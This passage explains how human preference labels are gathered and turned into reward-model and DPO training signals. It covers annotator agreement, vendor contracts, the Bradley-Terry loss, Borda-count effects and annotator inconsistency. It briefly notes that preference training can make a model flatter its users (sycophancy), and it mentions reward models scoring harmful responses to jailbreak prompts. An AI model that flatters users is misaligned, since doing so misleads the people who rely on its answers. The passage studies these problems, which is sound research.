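NVIDIA's annotators used a graded scale, on which "slightly better" and "better" are a smaller disagreement than "much better" for opposite sides. Quadratic weighting takes this into account by squaring the distance between the two answers:

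κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E<sub>ij</sub>*.

Here *O<sub>ij</sub>* is how often one annotator answers *i* while another answers *j*, and *E<sub>ij</sub>* is how often that would happen by chance. NVIDIA calculated the dataset's value of 0.890 after removing conflicting answers, so it is not directly comparable with the much lower older figures.

The raw labels in the earlier dataset had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average rating close to zero raised it to 0.878.

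Some of this increase is automatic. Suppose five people answer −3, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour Response 1. The procedure drops the two negative answers, averages the other three, and records that Response 2 is better. A pair with five valid answers always passes this filter. There is no tie option, so at least three people must favour the same response, and three answers on the same side are never more than two points apart. Even if all five people answered at random, the pair would pass, and kappa for the remaining answers would still be high.

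The labels may well still be good, since a raw kappa of 0.489 is well above chance and an average of several opinions is usually steadier than one. But the 0.890 figure measures agreement among answers that the filter kept because they matched, so the raw figure is the better guide to how often two annotators agree on a pair.

### Quality control

OpenAI screened annotators before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the candidates' judgements with their own. The pass mark was roughly 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking. Candidates who disagreed with the researchers too often were unlikely to be hired, so the later agreement between annotators partly reflects this selection.

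Anthropic screened workers by their writing instead. Its researchers guessed that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations would judge responses better, and writing was easier to check. They looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. The workers' modest agreement with the researchers suggests that the guess was only partly right, or that the two groups wanted different things from a response.

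Once work begins, researchers often check annotators by mixing a small set of pairs that they have carefully labeled themselves into everyone's ordinary work. Annotators who often disagree with these "golden labels" get more training or lose the job. This works well when a pair has a clear right answer. Otherwise, the golden label is just the researchers' preference, and annotators learn to imitate it.

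Bai and colleagues found that such checks didn't suit open-ended conversations. They asked workers to review one another's choices, but workers who discussed difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because their pairs were harder to judge. The models also changed so often that scores from different weeks were hard to compare. Removing people with low scores would have excluded some of the workers who produced the most difficult comparisons.

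Repeated labelling can catch mistakes that screening misses, but each pair takes more work. NVIDIA's 40,476 pairs took at least 120,000 judgements, which could have covered three times as many pairs with one label each. Anthropic preferred to put its effort into variety, hoping that errors would average out over a large dataset. The better approach probably depends on how often annotators make mistakes and how much the prompts differ, and neither project tested the alternative.

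Projects also remove annotators who do poor work. Anthropic banned a small number of workers for very poor data, and NVIDIA credits its high agreement partly to removing underperforming annotators. A newer reason for removal is using a chatbot. If an annotator pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice, the dataset will contain a synthetic label that is recorded as human. NVIDIA's vendors took measures against this, but an annotator who reads a chatbot's answer and types it by hand would be hard to catch.

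### Buying labels in batches

Most developers that want human labels buy them from a vendor that recruits and manages the annotators. In Lambert's experience, the two sides sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers data weekly, for perhaps six weeks in a smaller contract. The first weeks are mainly for calibration. The developer finds out where annotators have misunderstood the instructions, the vendor corrects the annotators, and the developer throws out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

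The schedule is hard to change because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code. A developer that would rather wait for a better model may have to take the labels anyway, and can end up with comparisons of responses from a model it no longer wants to train. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

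New customers may also struggle to find a vendor, because vendors have limited capacity and favour large budgets and well-known names. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid customers from releasing the data, which helps explain why so little of it is public. This is one practitioner's account, and large laboratories with long-standing contracts may have a different experience.

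### What the laboratories don't publish

Companies normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert has put a recovered copy online. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, so it doesn't show what OpenAI told labellers to prioritise when they labelled the training data.

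Outsiders don't know how many annotators label data for the large laboratories' latest models, what instructions they follow, how often they agree or how many of their labels remain after filtering. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders can't trace the steps from such a document through the labels to the trained model's behaviour.

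Indirect signs suggest that people still do part of the work. In May 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists for annotation, directly or through vendors, despite having the strongest models. The companies valued the specialists' work, but it's unclear how much of it was choosing between responses, because specialists also write difficult prompts and example answers.

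### Who the annotators are

The few available surveys describe very different groups. Of the 19 OpenAI contractors who answered a voluntary questionnaire, about three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Anthropic recruited many of its workers in the United States. Of the 28 regular workers who answered its survey, 68% were white and none was over 54. OpenAI could not legally hire people on the basis of demographics, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

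The mix of countries in NVIDIA's much larger workforce also varies by task. People in the United States made up 57% of the annotators for general prompts but only 25% of those for code, of whom another 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. A reward model trained on all the data therefore learns from quite different populations for code and for general prompts.

The way workers are paid can also affect their work. Anthropic paid by the task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and by the hour on Upwork, a site for freelancers. The two groups of regular workers were about the same size, but the Mechanical Turk group produced at least 80% of all comparisons in a typical week. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with hourly pay.

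### Should the person who wrote the prompt also judge?

Unlike people judging responses to their own prompts, OpenAI's contractors had to guess what customers meant. They had instructions to skip any prompt that was too unclear, and they or their colleagues marked about 8% of the training prompts as ambiguous.

On the other hand, a writer who rewards agreement could teach the model to flatter its users, a tendency known as sycophancy. People also ask about things they don't know, which makes them poor judges of whether the answer is true. A stranger with relevant expertise and a search engine may judge that better. Lambert traces the question of separating the two roles to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and adds that separation is hardly practical in a live conversation, where someone has to choose a response before the next message can be written.

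NVIDIA takes prompts from real users and has specialists judge the responses. When users of a chat product choose between two responses, they both write the prompt and judge the answers. They wanted to ask their questions, which is often not true of paid workers who invent prompts, but they have no instructions and little reason to check facts.

A direct test would have both the writer and an independent judge label the same pairs, including some in which one response flatters the writer and the other corrects a mistake. Anthropic came close in its peer reviews, which compared the writer's choices with another worker's. But the researchers wanted to measure the quality of the workers' conversations, and a disagreement could mean either that the writer was flattered or that the reviewer had missed the point of the question.

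## How choices are turned into a training signal

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce a number, the loss. A record that reads "A is better" is not yet such a number. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items that people compare in pairs. It gives each response a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

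P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

A and B are two responses to the same prompt. *r*(A) is the reward model's score for A given that prompt, written in full as *r*(*x*, *y*) for prompt *x* and response *y*. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 0.5. It rises to 0.88 if A's score is 2 higher than B's, and to 0.993 if it is 5 higher.

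The formula comes from assuming that an annotator perceives each response's score with some random error and picks whichever response seems better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the logistic curve corresponds to errors that follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. Other error distributions give other curves.

The model also implies that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, because the odds of preferring A to B are e raised to the difference between their scores. If annotators prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C by four to one. Real annotators may instead prefer A by three to one, or may even prefer C.

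### From labels to a loss

Suppose a dataset has *n* records and the labels are independent of one another. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to all the labels at once, which is the product of *n* probabilities. Training looks for the scores that make it as large as possible. Because the product of thousands of probabilities is too small to compute with, engineers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A minus sign then makes it a quantity to reduce, and dividing by *n* gives an average:

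*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln σ( *r*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>w,i</sub>*) − *r*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>l,i</sub>*) ).

This is the reward model's loss. As before, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen response and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, and *i* counts the records.

If the reward model currently scores Response A in the sourdough pair at 1.2 and Response B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the model gives a probability of σ(0.8), about 0.69, to an annotator choosing A. The annotator chose A, so the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, the model's probability for that choice would have been only 0.31.

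| | Label says A | Label says B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to this label | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Loss | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Push on A's score | Up, 0.31 | Down, 0.69 |
| Push on B's score | Down, 0.31 | Up, 0.69 |

The push is the slope of the loss with respect to each score, with its sign reversed because training lowers the loss. Its size is always one minus the probability the model gave to the label, so less probable labels move the scores more. Flipping the label reverses the push and makes it more than twice as large, so an annotator's misclick moves the scores further in the wrong direction than a correct label would have moved them in the right one.

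The labels' pushes on the scores cancel when the share of annotators who choose each response matches the model's predicted probability. If the model gives A a 0.69 probability of being preferred over B and 69 of 100 annotators choose A, their combined push toward A is 69 × 0.31, and the other 31 produce an equal push toward B of 31 × 0.69. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar text.

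If every label on a pair favors the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores widens, so no finite gap is best. This is usually the case because most pairs have only one label. Limits on training time, penalties on large values and conflicting labels on similar pairs keep the scores finite.

### Scores without a natural zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the example makes them 101.2 and 100.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the loss does not change. The loss also stays the same if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. In Liu and colleagues' statistical terms, pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

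A score of 1.2 doesn't mean that a response is good. If two answers about shark bones are both wrong, the less absurd one could still score 1.2, or even 50. Nor do the labels show that a sourdough answer scoring 1.2 is better than a tax answer scoring 0.4, because nobody compared the two. The network's scores for them may look comparable, but any such comparison depends on how the network generalises. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that human demonstrations averaged zero, but that zero point was a convention, not something the model learned from the labels.

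The lack of a fixed zero point in reward scores does no harm in reinforcement learning, because adding a constant raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally. It does matter when a developer wants to keep only responses that score above a threshold.

What the differences mean depends on how the pairs came about. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out the case of a developer who draws every chosen response from one source and every rejected response from another, independently. The Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, and the score it recovers is

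*r*(*x*, *y*) = ln( *p*<sub>+</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>−</sub>(*y* | *x*) ),

where *p*<sub>+</sub> and *p*<sub>−</sub> are the probabilities that the two sources would write *y*. The reward model becomes a detector of sources. This is the mathematical form of the earlier worry about pairing human text with machine text. The only judgement of quality in such data is the developer's decision about which source is better.

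Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold, training still finds the closest probabilities the model can express, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Common pairs therefore get a better fit than rare ones.

### Using more of the label

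The plain loss ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Meta's Llama 2, in 2023, put the strength back with a margin *m*:

*L* = −ln σ( *r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*) − *m* ).

The chosen response now needs a larger lead before the loss becomes small. In one of the two versions Meta tried, *m* was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for nearly equal pairs. With a margin of 1, the sourdough pair's lead of 0.8 is too small, so its loss rises from 0.37 to about 0.80 and the size of the gradient for each score grows from 0.31 to 0.55. Meta found that the margin helped mainly on pairs that were easy to separate. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew.

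NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes another option, multiplying the loss by the strength. A label with strength 3 then counts as much as three copies of a label with strength 1.

A soft label replaces the choice with a probability *q* that A is better. It can be the share of annotators who chose A, or come from the probabilities an LLM judge gives to the two options. The loss is a weighted average of the losses for the two possible labels:

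*L* = −*q* ln σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) ln σ(−*d*), with *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B).

If *q* is 0.65, the best difference between the two scores is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The sourdough pair's current difference of 0.8 is larger than this, so training would bring the two scores slightly closer together, even though the label favours A. Unlike a plain label, a soft label therefore limits how far apart training pushes the scores.

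The simplest treatment of a tie is a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the scores together. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. It makes one annotator's verdict of "equally good" indistinguishable from two annotators who flatly disagree. A model with ties as a third outcome avoids that. In the version that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a response must lead by more than a threshold *h* to win clearly:

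P(A preferred) = σ(*d* − *h*), P(B preferred) = σ(−*d* − *h*), and a tie takes the remaining probability.

If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's and the threshold for a tie is 0.4, annotators choose A 60% of the time, choose B 23% of the time and call a tie 17% of the time. The threshold can be learned during training along with the scores.

### From scores to a policy

The policy π then learns to write responses with high scores. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

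E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β KL( π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub> ).

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the penalty for departing from the reference model. KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>) is the average of ln( π(*y* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) ) over the policy's own responses, and β sets its weight. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write some response, the penalty for that response is β × ln 10. At β = 0.1 this is 0.23, which is too small to cancel a lead of 0.8.

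The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either sourdough answer. At β = 1, the best policy writes A 2.2 times as often as B, the same 69 to 31 split that the reward model predicts for annotators. At β = 0.1, it writes A about 3,000 times as often. Halpern and colleagues warn that a weak penalty can magnify small errors in the scores in this way. Actual training stops well short of the exact optimum, but it moves in that direction.

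Direct preference optimization starts from the same formula. Solving it for *r* and substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, because *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses and cancels:

*L*<sub>DPO</sub> = −ln σ( β [ ln( π(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *x*) ) − ln( π(*y<sub>l</sub>* | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>l</sub>* | *x*) ) ] ).

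At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is ln 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. It would fall by the same amount if the probability of the chosen response halved and that of the rejected one dropped to an eighth of its starting value. The loss depends only on the chosen response's ratio divided by the rejected one's, so it can improve while the policy becomes less likely to write the response that the annotator chose.

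### When annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone picks the response they prefer. The average loss, −0.6 ln σ(*d*) − 0.4 ln σ(−*d*), is lowest where σ(*d*) = 0.6, so the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A. This calculation doesn't include how strongly each annotator prefers a response. If A were worth one unit to each person in the majority and B ten units to each person in the minority, B would be much better on average, but the labels would be the same.

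Policy training can then widen the gap. If the two responses were equally likely before training and β = 0.1, the best policy writes A about 98% of the time. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider an example with the same split and argue that a fairer policy would write the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. The formula gives that result at β = 1.

The losses that account for strength of preference give different results here. If "slightly better" counts once and "much better" three times, the best difference is ln(0.6/1.2), which puts B ahead by about 0.69. Llama 2's margins of 1/3 and 1 would put A ahead by about 0.26. Both methods assume that "much better" means the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful given how differently NVIDIA's two vendors used the scale.

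Plain labels can accidentally carry some information about preference strength, because people make more mistakes on close calls. Suppose each annotator follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with a difference of 0.5 in favour of A for the majority and 3 in favour of B for the minority. Members of the majority then choose A only 62% of the time, while the minority almost always chooses B. Only 39% of the labels favour A, so B wins. This effect is unreliable, however. Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce exactly the same win rates and still differ in which response is better for people on average.

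DPO has the same difficulty. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, it replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one without adding any theory of whose preferences count.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the fitted scores represent when labels depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity, mood or criterion. They proved that training then ranks the responses by a voting rule called Borda count.

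In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For preference labels, a response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response to the same prompt. One response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

At the lowest loss, the gradient with respect to each score is zero, so the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over all its opponents, equals the response's average win rate in the labels, which is its Borda count. Since a higher score always raises a response's predicted win rate, ranking responses by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

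An example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how odd the result can be. Five people rank three colours:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people put blue first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts red about 0.31 above blue, which predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when in fact 60% prefer blue. Red's score is too high because all five people preferred red to green.

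Blue would have won if green had not been a candidate. Everyone ranks green directly below red, as they might rank a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the same answer. The fitted scores can therefore depend on which responses were in the candidate pool and how many versions of each answer it contained. Halpern and colleagues think this is a particular risk with language models because the models produce paraphrases easily. The researchers describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though someone must decide what counts as close.

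The harm the Borda rule does depends on the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if this context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit. The two orders can differ when a response matters much more to some people than to others. The paper gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from the labels to leave it out, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly has its own dangers. No method that uses only the comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

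One test of the idea used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, in which annotators judged one half for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. The models then scored pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

| Labels used for training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
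|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model treats the two criteria like two groups of voters, so a harmful answer can win if it is helpful enough. The researchers instead propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, with a wider range where the labels conflict. In one version, ranking responses by the bottom of that range reduced how often a harmful answer won from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested the reward models only on existing responses, so the results don't show how a policy trained with them would behave.

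### Majorities and other alternatives

Xiao and colleagues replied in 2025 that the Borda result is less of a problem in practice than in theory, because developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the recorded win rate is always 0 or 1. They prove that under this condition, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

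The proof is sound but less reassuring than it seems. With one label per pair, the "majority" is whichever annotator happened to see the pair. If one of the two red supporters had judged red against blue, the reward model would have learned that red wins. Disagreement also returns when a reward model generalises, because it draws on different people's labels for similar pairs. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels.

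For pairs with several labels, they recommend taking a majority vote first, then training on the winner. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. Blue beats both other colours, so it comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already take majority votes, mainly to remove noise. The drawback is that a 51% majority has the same effect on training as a unanimous vote.

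Another alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not give each response a single score. Scores cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Nash learning instead trains a policy directly on pairwise win rates, aiming for one whose responses win at least half the time against those of any rival policy. If the three majorities in the cycle are equal, that policy would produce each response a third of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the largest factor by which average benefit can fall below the best achievable. For annotators who choose very consistently, that factor is at least about twice as large for RLHF and DPO as for Nash learning, even without the penalty term, and can be far larger with it. However, Nash learning would not help the 40% who strongly prefer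 B, because the policy would still always produce a response that beats every rival.

All these guarantees are for idealised models. A real reward model has to score every response with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order to the one every annotator chose. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a training procedure for linear rewards that provably respects both unanimous and majority preferences. None of these results measures how often the failures occur in deployed models.

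### Who supplied the label

Some extensions include the annotator. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a reliability value for each annotator, so that a careless annotator's labels count for less. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify which types of people make up the population. Both approaches need a dataset that records who made each choice.

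The standard losses have no variable for the source of a label, so in *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) could use the same DPO loss to train some models on human preference data and others on synthetic data. A soft label of 0.6 has the same effect on training whether six out of ten people chose A or a single LLM judge gave A a probability of 0.6.

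## What a human preference label measures

The training losses treat a label as a possibly inaccurate report of a preference the annotator holds. For many pairs this is reasonable. An annotator who knows that Spain won Euro 2024 will prefer the response that names Spain, and would choose it again next month. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for the assumption to hold: annotators must share an understanding of the criterion, their views must last from one occasion to the next, and the task must record those views without distorting them. Pairs with a clear difference in quality probably meet all three.

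The researchers are more doubtful about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support because of findings from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion, but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often form a judgement while answering. For example, describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% mortality rate changes people's choices, although the information is the same.

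### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, where people score model responses on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same response.

| Kind | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
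| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or doesn't pay attention | A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
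| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A response agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

A developer can separate these by asking for the same judgement again under slightly different conditions. Repeating an item in a later session can reveal non-attitudes. Rewording it without changing its meaning can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two responses shows whether the annotator favours a position on the screen, and asking about related items shows whether the annotator takes a coherent view of a subject.

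Showing an annotator the same pair twice helps estimate how often they guess. Suppose they have a firm preference on a share *s* of pairs and guess on the rest. Their two answers then match with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. If 80% of repeats match, *s* is 0.6, so the annotator is guessing on 40% of pairs. This works only if people don't remember their first answers, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats.

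Annotators can pass every consistency test and still understand the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on, so their labels measure different things. Detecting this requires interviewing annotators or statistically comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

### Evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

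Most preference datasets never show the same item to the same person twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Both provide scores rather than the usual choice between two responses, and a person whose scores drift by 30 points might still choose the same response in every side-by-side comparison. The limitations listed in *PluriHarms* include its focus on prompts instead of responses and its use of English-speaking annotators in the United States.

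A search for near-identical items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart found 136 cases among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, which suggests the inconsistency isn't confined to a few careless people.

However, the PRISM figures are hard to interpret. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and a different response may deserve a different score. An appendix reports a larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with an inconsistency rate of 55%, but doesn't explain why the counts differ. PRISM participants score several models' answers to the same prompt, as in the earlier example about South Africa's president. If the larger pool matched pairs by prompt alone, it would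 count an ordinary preference for one answer over another as an inconsistency. The median of 56% is close to that pool's rate, so it may have the same problem.

A stricter test kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. The researchers see this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so their method produced some of the pattern.

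These 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They acknowledge this and add that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could look exactly alike. The result is still worrying for pairs of trivial responses, because if someone can score the same greeting 10 and 100, their choice between two greetings may mean very little.

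PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts instead. They found seven similar pairs and judged three of the pairs equivalent. In those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. On a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

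The reactor prompts may not seem equivalent to every reader. Annotators gave them average scores of 80 and 65, and some may have read the second as an engineering question. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others could disagree, according to the paper. In the four remaining pairs, that researcher expected one prompt to be more harmful. Only 7.9% of the paired ratings were clearly the reverse of what the researcher expected, while 65% showed little difference between the prompts.

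### The 18.6% figure

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. The measure of inconsistency here is different. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

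inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that annotator's scores.

A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy prompts 90, 95, 95, 95 and 100, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variances are 10 and 800. If random groups of each person's scores have a variance of 900, the ratios of theme variance to random-group variance are about 0.01 and 0.89. The second annotator looks far less consistent, but may have paid more attention to the details of each prompt and might give the same five scores next month. The ratio measures how uniformly people score a theme,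 not whether their views are stable.

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. The scale may explain part of this. Someone who finds every privacy prompt very harmful will score them all near 100, which leaves little room for variation within the theme. Dividing by the person's overall variance only partly corrects for that. The correlation also doesn't show that the stricter annotators were right.

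To simulate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The researchers don't explain in the appendix how these counts lead to 18.6%.

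The second count matters because some reversals would happen whichever half of the annotators remained. A comparison with random halves would show how many, but the paper doesn't report one. "Removing inconsistent annotators" meant removing half the pool, although the paper's discussion describes it as removing only the most inconsistent people.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model, and how common these problems are in the data that companies use. Most annotators' ratios were below 1, so their judgements had more structure than random grouping would produce. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by selecting annotators on those traits.

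The paper makes a good case for testing consistency, even though its estimates of the problem are uncertain. In its example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project costs another $250. A developer that repeated ordinary preference pairs in this way would get more direct evidence than either dataset provides.

### Length, formatting and confidence

When annotators have no clear preference, how they choose can matter more than how many of them there are. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 40 prefer response B, 20 prefer response A, and 40 have no clear preference. If those last 40 flip coins, B wins by about 60 to 40. If they all pick the longer response and A is longer, A wins by 60 to 40.

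Length is known to influence preference labels, and it accounted for about a third of one improvement that Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) studied Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, adding four measurements to the text that reward models received: length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Each measurement had a weak effect alone, but their interactions influenced what the models learned.

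With these additions, the models' scores for separating chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is indirect evidence about people, because the added measurements mostly summarise text the models already had, and the improvement could come from information these models had failed to extract from it. The labels also date from 2022, and today's annotators compare much better responses.

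An average preference for longer responses can hide large differences between people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators often disagreed about how much detail a response should have, and that they also disagreed about the use of headings, lists and paragraphs. A reward model can therefore learn to favour bulleted lists because annotators chose them slightly more often, even though many annotators preferred paragraphs.

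A confident tone can also affect whether people notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of responses and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and contradictions of information in the prompt had much smaller effects. Annotators also reported more factual errors when a response appeared with the wrong prompt, although its facts hadn't changed. Their poor opinion of the response may have led them to find more faults in it.

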